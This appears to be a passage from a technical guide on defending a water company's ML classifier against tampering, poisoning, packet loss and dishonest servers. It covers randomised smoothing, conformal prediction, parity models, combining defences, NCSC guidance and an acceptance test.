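Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with at least the stated radius. The table gives figures for ImageNet, including a recent measurement of standard smoothing by Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*

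| Test | Radius | Certified accuracy | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 49% | About 100,000 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 37% | About 100,000 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 2.0 | 19% | About 100,000 |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues | 0.14 | 56% | 2,000 |

The 2026 figure is higher partly because the radius is small. A radius of 1.0 is itself modest for a photograph, since it allows 1,000 pixels to change by about 8 brightness levels each, out of 255. In 2019, certifying one image took 110 seconds on a graphics processor.

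This takes much less computation with a small classifier. With 2,000 copies of each of its 10,000 daily readings, the water company needs about 230 model runs per second, which one server could probably handle. With 100,000 copies, it needs about 11,600 per second.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also propose using a quick test, tuned on examples from normal use, to decide whether to approve each prediction. This takes 51 model runs instead of 2,000, but in their experiment it approved 56% of images instead of 70%. The guarantee is also weaker, because it only ensures that, on average, at most a chosen share of inputs, here 5%, will be approved although an attacker has changed their label. The researchers state that it doesn't apply to any particular class. Only 2% of the company's training readings are contaminated, so the guarantee could hold even if the test wrongly approved every altered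 reading of contaminated water.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast, with much higher accuracy. Its method certified 81% of small photographs at a radius of 3, compared with 29% for the best earlier method in its table. This radius is measured as the plain sum of the changes, so it can't be compared with the radii above. The method replaces the model near each input with a linear approximation, so an owner should check how closely the approximation matches the real model before relying on the gain.

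Tests on data other than images are rarer. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used network traffic measurements, which are more like sensor readings than images are. The smoothed classifier withstood attacks more often than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. However, the attacks were built using a substitute model, and attacks built for the real classifier might narrow the gap.

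### Noise that an attacker can change or predict

The certificate depends on the noise as well as the model. The formula assumes the noise follows the stated bell curve, and the 0.1% error rate assumes the noise is independent of the reading.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked the first assumption by tampering with the random number generator, which made smoothing overstate or understate robustness by up to 81 times. NIST's suggested randomness tests, run with default settings, did not detect the tampering.

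*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) lists randomised smoothing among the targets of such attacks, and its survey of machine-learning software shows that the second assumption can fail too. Anyone who knows a program's seed, its starting value, can compute the same noise. Keras, a popular library, uses a fixed piece of text as its default seed. PyTorch usually takes its seed from the operating system's secure source of randomness but uses the clock on 32-bit Windows. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can search for a reading whose noisy copies lead the model to a wrong prediction. This should be easier with 100 copies than with 100,000.

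The company should therefore draw a fresh seed from the operating system's secure source after each reading arrives. It should also verify the software that generates the noise, just as it verifies the model file. Comparing a large sample of the noise with the intended bell curve can expose crude tampering, but Dahiya and colleagues found their subtler attack extremely hard to detect. Prabhu and colleagues know of no framework in their survey that runs a full set of statistical tests on its generators, so the owner has to run them.

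### Sets of answers with a chosen coverage

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a probability the owner chooses, called the coverage. It works with any classifier. For 95% coverage, the company would take these steps:

1. Collect 999 readings with checked labels that the model hasn't trained on. These are the calibration set.
2. For each reading, subtract the model's score for the correct label from 1. A high result means that the model did badly on that reading.
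3. Sort the results. The cut-off is the 950th smallest, because 95% of 999 + 1 is 950.
4. For a new reading, subtract the model's score for each label from 1, and include every label whose result is at or below the cut-off.

If the 950th smallest result is 0.20, a label needs a score of at least 0.80 to enter the set. For 99% coverage, the company uses the 990th smallest result, which might be 0.93, so a label needs a score of only 0.07.

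| Scores for "clean" and "contaminated" | Set with 95% coverage | Set with 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 and 0.03 | Clean | Clean |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | Clean | Clean, contaminated |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | Empty | Clean, contaminated |

This classifier is right 96% of the time, so it can return an empty set of labels for some readings and still reach 95%. The company should refer both empty sets and sets with two labels to staff. Smaller sets are more informative, and *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes training a model to avoid large ones.

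The proof assumes only that the calibration readings and the new reading are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The new reading's result is then equally likely to take any of 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of falling within the first 950.

That probability is an average over random draws of the calibration set and the new reading. For a given calibration set of 999 readings, the true coverage typically differs from 95% by about 0.7 percentage points. The probability is also an average over all kinds of water, so if 2% of readings are contaminated, the prediction sets could leave out "contaminated" for all of those readings and still reach 98% coverage. The company should therefore calculate a separate cut-off for each label from readings that have that label. This takes at least 19 checked contaminated readings for 95%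 coverage and 99 for 99% coverage.

Poisoned training data can't break the guarantee as long as the calibration set and new readings remain exchangeable, because the proof holds for any model. The prediction sets may become larger or less useful. But an attacker who chooses the new readings breaks exchangeability, and so does a change of season or firmware. To detect this, the company can draw its 50 random checks a day from all readings and count how many prediction sets contain the right label. Over a month, coverage of 92% instead of 95% would be clearly distinguishable from chance variation.

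### Poisoned calibration data

An attacker who lowers some of the calibration results also lowers the cut-off, so more prediction sets leave out the right label. The company can compensate if it knows how many results the attacker may have replaced. If that number is at most 20, at least 950 of the 970 smallest results must be genuine, so the 970th is at least as high as the cut-off from clean data. Using the 970th result as the cut-off therefore restores the 95% guarantee.

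The next table shows how this affects the sets. It uses the earlier example of 10,000 predictions in three groups and gives every reading the average score of its group.

| Results that the attacker may have replaced | Safe cut-off | Value if nobody tampered | Readings with both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950th smallest | 0.20 | 0 |
| 20 | 970th smallest | 0.80 | 500 |
| 40 | 990th smallest | 0.93 | 1,000 |
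| 50 | None | None | 10,000 |

With 50 replaced results, the company would need the 1,000th smallest of 999, which doesn't exist. Every set would then have to contain every label, so the guarantee would hold but rule nothing out. If the 20 stations supply equal shares of the calibration set, each supplies about 50 results, so one compromised station is enough to make 95% coverage meaningless. The company should therefore calibrate only on readings that it has checked independently.

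The attacker can also raise results to make the sets larger. If the company uses the 970th result as its cut-off and the attacker replaces 20 low results with high ones, the cut-off rises to the original 990th. This doubles the number of readings with two labels from 500 to 1,000, which is more than the 600 that staff can review in a day.

In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) protect against both kinds of tampering and against poisoned training data. They train separate models on separate parts of the training data, as in the voting method described earlier, and use each label's share of the votes as its score. They split the calibration data into groups, compute one set of labels from each group and keep only the labels that appear in enough of the sets.

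With 20 groups and 95% coverage, the rule keeps a label that appears in at least 17 sets. If "contaminated" appears in 19, an attacker has to corrupt at least three groups to remove it. If it appears in 14, the attacker has to corrupt at least three to add it. As in the voting method, one altered reading can affect two groups.

The certificate shows, for each individual set, that poisoning up to a stated amount can neither add nor remove a label. The coverage is still an average and applies to clean data. The number 17 comes from a calculation that assumes 20 independent sets, but all 20 judge the same reading with the same scores. Measuring the coverage on further checked readings would also be sensible.

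### Conformal prediction on altered readings

An attacker who alters new readings can lower coverage without changing the calibration data. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites earlier work in which standard conformal prediction lost its coverage under small changes to the input.

One remedy combines conformal prediction with randomised smoothing. The company averages the model's scores over noisy copies of each reading and uses these averages throughout. The formula for the vote share also limits how far an attacker can shift an average. With σ = 0.5 and changes of size up to 0.25, an average of 0.80 can fall no lower than 0.63. If a label needed 0.80 to enter the set, the company lowers the requirement to 0.63, and the set still includes the right label whenever it would have without the attack.

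This enlarges the sets only slightly at 95% coverage, but at 99% the requirement falls from 0.07 to 0.024, so even a reading with averages of 0.97 and 0.03 gets both labels. The sets grow fastest when the company wants both high coverage and a large radius.

The averages are estimated from a limited number of copies, so the company has to widen the sets a little more to allow for chance. Earlier methods needed about 10,000 noisy copies per input to keep the sets at an acceptable size. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) presents a method that produces smaller sets with far fewer copies, such as 150 for small photographs, because it turns each score into a yes or no and needs only one certificate for the whole procedure.

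*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) reviews several other versions, including some that bound the effect of poisoning and some that analyse the neural network directly. It concludes that they either make the prediction sets larger or fail against other types and sizes of attack. An owner should use the threat model to choose the size of change before calibrating, because coverage is not guaranteed for larger changes.

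If an attacker controls only some measurements, it may be better to base the score on what the attacker can't change. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) takes this approach with network traffic and aims for an exact guarantee. If station 7's chlorine probe is the only exposed part, a score that ignores chlorine stays the same no matter how much the attacker changes that reading. However, the score loses whatever information chlorine would have added, and the guarantee fails if the attacker reaches a second probe.

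### Training for missing measurements

A classifier trained in the ordinary way may rely on one feature because it was the most informative in the training data, so an attacker does the most harm by blocking that feature. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, train a linear classifier to withstand this attack. For every training example, they assume that an attacker deletes the K features that help the classifier most, and they choose the weights that minimise the resulting loss.

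A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose two models both give a contaminated reading a total of 2.0, and training adds a penalty whenever the total falls below 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| From conductivity | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| From chlorine | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| From cloudiness | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total without the most helpful measurement | 0.4 | 1.3 |
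| Penalty in ordinary training | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty with K = 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

Both models score equally well on this reading under ordinary training, but model B scores better under the new method. The opponent may delete different features from each example, but its best choice is always to delete the K features with the largest contributions. Training therefore reduces to a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

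Globerson and Roweis compared their method with an ordinary support vector machine on pairs of handwritten digits, using 50 training images per digit. Their method lost less accuracy as they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels. The best K was much smaller than the number of deleted pixels, probably because random deletions do less damage than an opponent's. In a test on one researcher's email, their method filtered spam better until they had deleted about 20 of the 185 word features. Beyond that, neither method did better than always choosing the more common class.

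The training minimises an upper limit on errors on the training data when an opponent deletes up to K features. It does not certify the prediction for a new reading. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* later developed related training methods and proved statistical limits on their error. In the original method, a deleted feature must also become zero, which is the mean if the company has centred its measurements. The method does not cover an attacker who substitutes some other value, so the server must recognise a missing value and fill in the mean itself.

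Because each reading has only nine measurements, the company can test any classifier for this weakness directly. There are nine ways to delete one measurement and 36 ways to delete two. An engineer can run every checked reading through all 45 deletions and report the share that keeps the right label each time. If that share falls sharply when two measurements are missing, the device should decline readings that are missing two.

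### Rebuilding a lost prediction

Sometimes the reading arrives but the answer doesn't, because a server has failed or an attacker has blocked its connection. The company could send every reading to two servers, at twice the cost. Storage systems save space by keeping the sum of two numbers instead of a second copy of each. If one number is lost, they can recover it by subtracting the other from the sum.

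The same trick fails for most models. Suppose two inputs are 3 and 4, which sum to 7. A model that doubles its input returns 14 for the sum, and subtracting its output for the first input, 6, correctly gives 8 for the second. A model that squares its input returns 49 for the sum, and subtracting 9 gives 40 instead of 16. Neural networks behave more like the squaring model.

Kosaian, Rashmi and Venkataraman (2019), in *Parity Models*, solve this by training an extra model for the sum. In the squaring example, it would learn to return 25 for the input 7. For the water company, the steps would be:

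1. Send reading A to one server and reading B to another.
2. Add the two readings, measurement by measurement, and send the sum to the parity model on a third server.
3. If B's answer doesn't arrive, subtract A's scores from the parity model's output.

If A's scores are 0.97 and 0.03 and the parity model returns 1.05 and 0.95, the rebuilt scores for B are 0.08 and 0.92, so B is probably contaminated.

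One parity model can serve a group of k readings, which reduces the computation needed but makes the sum of the readings harder to interpret. Kosaian and colleagues measured the effect on small photographs with a model that was 93% accurate. They report the loss in overall accuracy when up to 10% of predictions are missing, from which the accuracy of the rebuilt predictions can be calculated.

| Group size (k) | Extra servers | Loss in overall accuracy | Accuracy of rebuilt predictions |
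|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.4 points | About 89% |
| 3 | 33% | 1.9 points | About 74% |
| 4 | 25% | 4.1 points | About 52% |
| No parity model, fixed default answer | None | 8.3 points | About 10% |

Across all the image and speech tests, predictions rebuilt from groups of two were at most 6.5 points less accurate than the originals. The method did worse at drawing a box around a bird in a photograph, where the average overlap with the correct box, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.945 to 0.674.

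These figures are measured averages and don't prove that any single prediction is correct. The company should label rebuilt predictions as rebuilt and have staff confirm any that would keep an intake open. One parity model can replace only one missing answer per group, so an attacker can defeat it by blocking two answers in the same group. The owner can add parity models so that each group tolerates more losses. Parity models don't help when a reading never arrives, because it can't be added to the sum.

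A false answer does more harm than a missing one. If A's server falsely reports 0.03 and 0.97, subtracting these from 1.05 and 0.95 gives 1.02 and −0.02 for B, so one dishonest server makes contaminated water look clean on another server's reading.

### Lost packets and false answers

Some systems split a large model across several devices, each of which runs a segment of a few layers and sends its intermediate results to the next. An attacker can then interrupt a prediction partway through. *Replica-Aware Split Inference for Edge IoT Systems* (2026) keeps copies of the segments on other devices, so that if one device fails, another can run its segment. An exact copy gives the same answer as the original, but it can be used only while a device holding it survives and can reach its neighbours.

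When only some packets are lost, training can help the model stay accurate. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) reviews methods that delete random parts of the intermediate results during training so that the model learns to work without them. Several stayed accurate under heavy packet loss without resending data. These methods usually require changing the model's parameters, which a customer can't do with a closed model.

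*Feature Partitioning and Semantic Equalization for Intrinsic Robustness in Semantic Communication* (2025) found that packet loss degraded convolutional networks, a common type of image model, more than Transformers when each packet carried some of the network's channels. The convolutional networks had concentrated the important information in a few channels, and spreading it more evenly improved the reconstructed images. Globerson and Roweis addressed the same weakness in linear classifiers. Training on random loss doesn't show how a model performs when an attacker chooses which packets to drop, so the owner should also test the model with the most important packets missing.

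Coded computing can handle servers that return false answers. Suppose each server's correct answer is a point on one straight line. Two points determine the line. With four points, one of them false, the other three still line up and expose it. With only three points, the owner can tell that something is wrong but can't tell which point is false. More generally, *Balancing Privacy and Robustness in Coded Computing Under Profiled Workers* (2026) proves that its scheme can find and cancel the false answers if their number is at most

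(N − s − K) ÷ 2, rounded down

where N is the number of servers, s is the number that don't reply, and K is a property of the code, which is 2 for a straight line. With 20 servers and K = 8, the scheme tolerates six false answers if every server replies, four if four are missing and one if ten are missing. An attacker who can delay honest servers therefore needs fewer dishonest ones.

The proof also assumes that the servers calculate without rounding errors, but real hardware always has them. *Robust Berrut-Approximated Coded Computing via Discrete Cosine Transforms* (2026) models rounding noise along with missing servers and false answers. Because rounding errors force the owner to tolerate small differences, a dishonest server may be able to return a slightly false answer undetected.

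*Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) describes a method that searches for dishonest servers by testing them in overlapping groups. The method reconstructs the result from different subsets of the servers' answers, uses the disagreements to locate the servers at fault, then repeats the calculation without them.

These codes are worth their complexity when the calculation is too large to repeat in full. The water company's classifier is small, so it can run each reading on three servers and accept a label that at least two return. This tolerates one false or missing answer, provided a single break-in can't give an attacker control of two servers.

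## Combining the measures and testing them together

Every measure so far ends in a check that can fail, so the water company must decide in advance what happens when one does. Suppose station 7 measures the river at 10:09. It numbers the reading, answers the server's latest challenge and computes a message authentication code. The server checks all three and compares the measurements with those from station 6 forty minutes earlier. The classifier, whose file matched the signed manifest when it loaded, then labels 2,000 noisy copies of the reading, with each label counting as one vote. If the vote is "clean" with a certified radius of at least 1, which covers the chlorine errors in the threat model, the intake stays open. Otherwise the reading goes to a technician. The log entry records the reading's hash and number, the model's hash, the vote, the radius and the decision.

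A failed check can stop the service, switch it to a fallback such as an older model, or only raise an alarm. An attacker who can make the check fail gains something from each of these responses.

| Failed check | Gain if the service stops | Gain if it falls back | Gain if it only raises an alarm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message code or number | One junk message shuts the intake | Reusing the last good reading hides new pollution | The forged reading counts until someone acts | Reject that message, and raise an alarm if no valid one arrives for ten minutes |
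| Agreement with neighbours | One faked probe shuts the intake | Ignoring station 7 hides a real plume | The false reading counts | Refer the reading and sample the water |
| Model file | Damaging one file turns the device off | The device runs an old model with a known weakness | The attacker's model keeps running | Load the last version that the company still approves, or stop if there is none |
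| Strength of the vote | Doubtful readings shut every intake | The attacker only has to satisfy a simpler rule | A weak prediction counts | Refer it, and close only station 7's intake after 30 minutes |
| Log entry | Filling the disk shuts the service | Someone on the device can edit a local log | The attack leaves no record | Keep a local copy, raise an alarm and stop after a day |

The company should consider who can cause each failure. Anyone on the link can send junk messages, so the response has to cause almost no disruption. Damaging a model file requires access to the device, so stopping the device is more reasonable in that case.

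According to *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, an owner should work out what would happen if the model's error rate jumped, and can't rely on the model to reveal the jump. The company therefore needs some fixed rules outside the model, such as closing an intake when conductivity exceeds a set limit, whatever the classifier predicts.

### Why defences undo one another

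Two defences that work separately can fail when combined. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, give two reasons. The later defence may repair a weakness that the earlier one depends on. For example, removing backdoors also removes a watermark that is itself a backdoor. The later defence may also overwrite the changes that the earlier one made to the model.

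Their method predicts conflicts from four questions, without training anything:

1. Do both defences act at the same stage, which can be before, during or after training?
2. If so, does the later defence change the whole model or data set? Expect a conflict if it does.
3. If they act at different stages, does the earlier defence rely on a weakness such as a backdoor? If not, expect no conflict.
4. If it does, does the later defence reduce that weakness? Expect a conflict if so.

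Duddu and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule, which predicts a conflict only when both defences act at the same stage. They took results for eight pairs from earlier studies and tested 30 new pairs on pictures of clothing and faces, with five runs each. A pair counted as a conflict if, on either set of pictures, either defence did clearly worse than it did alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that a method identifies correctly.

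| | Four questions | Same-stage rule |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pairs predicted correctly | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 40% |
| New pairs predicted correctly | 27 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 36% |

The simple rule found no conflicts, while the four questions found five of the eight among the new pairs. Adjusting the defences' settings resolved one of the three that the questions missed, which raised balanced accuracy to 86%. The paper's text gives 18 correct predictions for the simple rule on the new pairs, but its breakdown adds up to 16.

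One of the missed conflicts was severe. Adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered inputs, gave 77% accuracy under attack on pictures of clothing and 37% on faces. Pruning, which removes parameters that seem to carry a backdoor, then cut these figures to 46% and 0%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 87% to 90% for clothing and from 73% to 80% for faces, so an owner who measured only accuracy on unaltered pictures would have thought pruning had improved the model.

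The method missed this conflict because question 2 applies only to defences at the same stage. Asking it about every pair would have caught the conflict, but would also have wrongly flagged four pairs that worked. The four questions are therefore an easy way to rule out bad combinations, but the owner still has to test the rest. Duddu and colleagues also combined three defences successfully, but they built those combinations from pairs that already worked, so the results don't show how often three defences conflict.

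Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) later tested more combinations in *Landseer*. They surveyed 35 defences, about 30% of which had no public code, and got 11 working in a common system. They ran about 700 combinations on small photographs and compared results with and without each defence, treating changes below 2% as negligible and those above 5% as severe. The results depended on the stage at which each defence acted and on the order of defences within a stage. Sharma and colleagues assumed that combining attacks creates no new kind of attack, which may be too optimistic.

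*Defenses at Odds* (2026) reports similar results for language models. Across 144 ordered combinations of safety, privacy and fairness defences, a new defence sometimes met its own goal while weakening an earlier one. The effect varied with the pair, the order and the model. Each combination had only one training run, so some of the conflicts may be due to chance. A defence can also increase a risk it wasn't designed to address. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing such effects, cites evidence that adversarial training can make a model leak more private data and treat groups less fairly.

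The water company's own measures could easily conflict. Suppose it retrains without each station in turn to find and remove harmful ones, then trains one voting model per remaining station. Whether station 3 stays depends on readings from every station, so an attacker at station 7 might get honest stations removed, and the certified radius no longer holds. The company can avoid this by judging each station only by how well its own model does on the trusted set. Coverage also holds only if the calibration readings went through the same input checks as the live ones.

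### When ordinary controls are enough

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue that most companies should start with ordinary controls instead of a robust model, one that is hard to fool with altered inputs. Robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation and usually lowers accuracy.

They work out how much accuracy is worth giving up. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, attackers alter a share p of its inputs, and every attack succeeds. Its error rate is (1 − p)(1 − A) + p. A robust model loses accuracy z but does equally well on altered and unaltered inputs, so its error rate is 1 − A + z. The two are equal when

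z = A × p

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and an attacker alters 1% of its inputs, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile. The water company's model is 96% accurate. If an attacker alters five of its 10,000 daily readings, a robust replacement can be at most 0.05 percentage points less accurate.

This assumes that all errors do equal harm. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit becomes 4.6 points. The decision therefore depends on the harm from a successful attack and the share of altered inputs, neither of which the company knows well. Random audits, which Raff and colleagues recommend, give an upper estimate of that share. If staff check 50 readings a day for 30 days and find no tampering, the company can be 95% confident that attackers alter less than 0.2% of readings. The checks must include a fresh water sample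 to detect a probe that someone has placed in a bucket.

Other controls in the paper include:

- signing each record together with its label;
- keeping old versions of the data to return to after an attack;
- requiring users to register, or adding hand-written rules that a request must also pass;
- retraining regularly, so that an attack built for the old model may stop working.

In one of the paper's cases, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's facial recognition check and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys, so that the office would not have had to rely on facial recognition.

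Ordinary controls don't work as well when attackers can study the model. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attacks succeeded 100% of the time with full knowledge of a model, but at most 33% of the time with partial knowledge. Cylance, for example, sold antivirus software that anyone could install and take apart. Researchers found text in it that marked programs as safe, and adding this text to malicious files got them past the detector. Raff and colleagues consider robust methods one of the few workable remedies in such cases. They also recommend these methods for governments, banks and suppliers whose models other companies build on, and for use after a theft of data.

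The water company falls partly under these exceptions. A public water supply may attract determined attackers, and anyone who steals a field device gets the model. Ordinary controls should still come first because they are cheap, but the company needs other measures too.

The argument is weakest on poisoning. Raff and colleagues set the probability of such attacks close to zero, based on their own judgement, and call them unrealistic. That is hard to accept for data from the web, because expired domains are cheap to buy and signatures don't expose a false source.

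### What the NCSC recommends

The NCSC takes poisoning more seriously but also puts much of the protection outside the model. The first edition of its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) says that ordinary components can often limit a model's effect on the wider system, though this may limit the model's benefits. The current edition, which DataGuidance's *UK* (2024) dates to 22 May 2024, describes layers of countermeasures that work together.

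Both editions advise using untrusted data only as a last resort. In 2022, the NCSC said it couldn't confidently recommend techniques for finding poisoned records, because researchers had mostly tested them in academic settings. The current edition still describes them that way. This is a good reason to put signed data and a trusted set ahead of statistical filters.

The first edition favours robust training more than Raff and colleagues do. It suggests adversarial training when an owner can't control the inputs and a failure would be catastrophic, which is close to the water company's situation. The current edition advises treating a retrained model as a new model, so the company should repeat its tests after each retraining. It also recommends hiding detailed scores from users who don't need them, because attackers can use the scores to design inputs. Staff who review referrals need the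 scores, so the company should restrict access by role.

The UK government has since published DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, and 80% of respondents to its consultation endorsed the plan. That is evidence of support for common rules, but not that the rules prevent attacks.

### An acceptance test

The NCSC does not describe either edition as a checklist or a way to grade a system, so the company needs its own test before relying on the measures.

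1. Build a copy of the system and replay 30 ordinary days through it. Count the false alarms and referrals.
2. Set pass marks, such as detection within 30 minutes and no more than one false alarm a day.
3. Tamper with one item in each of the 12 cells of the attacker's table.
4. If the item carries a signature, test it twice, once with tampering after signing, which the signature check should catch, and once with tampering before.
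5. Record whether and when the system detects the tampering, any false alarms, extra referrals and service lost.
6. Give another tester the code, the thresholds and the results, and several days to find a way around the defences. Repeat the test with those attacks.
7. Switch off one measure at a time and repeat. With eight measures this takes eight more rounds, whereas testing every combination would take 256.

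The table gives an example for each cell and the response to expect.

| Target | Altered | Noise added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Change one label: training doesn't start | Shift a station's chlorine values before signing: its trust score falls | Delete a batch: the gap in the log raises an alarm |
| Model | Change one byte: the device loads the last approved version | Change a parameter in memory: the checksum catches it within ten minutes | Block a new version: the daily version notice runs out |
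| Model updates | Multiply one update by ten: clipping shrinks it | Add random values to one update: accuracy holds for every class | Drop one update: the server records the gap |
| Inputs | Change a value on the link: the server rejects the message | Jitter the cloudiness at the probe: a technician gets the reading | Silence one station: an alarm follows within ten minutes |

The next table gives a worked example of the last cell, using **invented results**. Station 7 sends a reading every three minutes, and its intake closes 30 minutes after an alarm. The attack lasts six hours.

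| Invented result | Attacker drops every reading | Adaptive attacker lets every third reading through |
|---|---|---|
| Readings lost | 120 | 80 |
| Attacks detected | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Typical delay | 10 minutes | 15 hours |
| False alarms in 30 ordinary days | 6 | 6 |
| Extra referrals | 0 | 0 |
| Service lost | Intake closed for 5 hours 20 minutes | None, but the intake runs on a third of the readings |

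The adaptive attacker knows about the ten-minute alarm and lets a reading through every nine minutes. Staff discover the attack only from the next day's count of missing messages, so the system misses the 30-minute mark even though it detects every attack.

An alarm for more than three missing readings in an hour would catch this attack within 18 minutes. The company then has to replay the ordinary days, because the new rule may raise more false alarms. If false alarms rise from six to 21, the system still passes. An attacker who knows the new rule can still drop three readings an hour, or 15% of them, and the company must decide whether it can accept that loss.

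The company should repeat each attack several times, especially if a check involves chance. Even 20 detections in 20 runs show only that the detection rate is at least 86%, with 95% confidence.

### Which measures come first

The best order for the measures depends on what the owner receives from others. This ranking starts with those that need few resources and rest on modest assumptions. It is a judgement, because the studies behind the measures used different systems and attacks.

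| Owner | Measure, in order | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads a model | 1. Check the publisher's signature and refuse files that run code | Seconds per load | Nobody has stolen the signing account |
| | 2. Test each class on trusted examples | Checked examples | The fault shows without a trigger |
| | 3. Refer weak predictions and audit some accepted ones | Staff time | An attacker can't flood the reviewers |
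| | 4. Use randomised smoothing | Thousands of model runs per input | The attacker makes only small changes |
| Trains on outside data | 1. Sign and hash each batch, and keep a copy | Storage and key management | The source was honest when it signed |
| | 2. Build a trusted set that includes rare cases | Laboratory tests | Attackers can't reach it |
| | 3. Retrain without each source in turn | One training run per source, plus one | Bad sources don't work together |
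| | 4. Vote among models trained on separate sources | Lower accuracy and more model runs | Attackers control too few sources to change the vote |
| Runs many devices | 1. Give each device its own key, number its messages and watch for silence | Key management | The device itself is honest |
| | 2. Sign model versions and send notices that expire | A short daily message | Devices check them |
| | 3. Track accuracy for each class and which devices take part | Checked examples | The examples cover the class under attack |
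| | 4. If the devices train together, combine updates with a median or trimmed mean | Lost information from unusual devices | Most devices are honest |

The water company is all three kinds of owner, so it should start with the first measure in each group. An owner who expects dishonest sources should move voting up the list.
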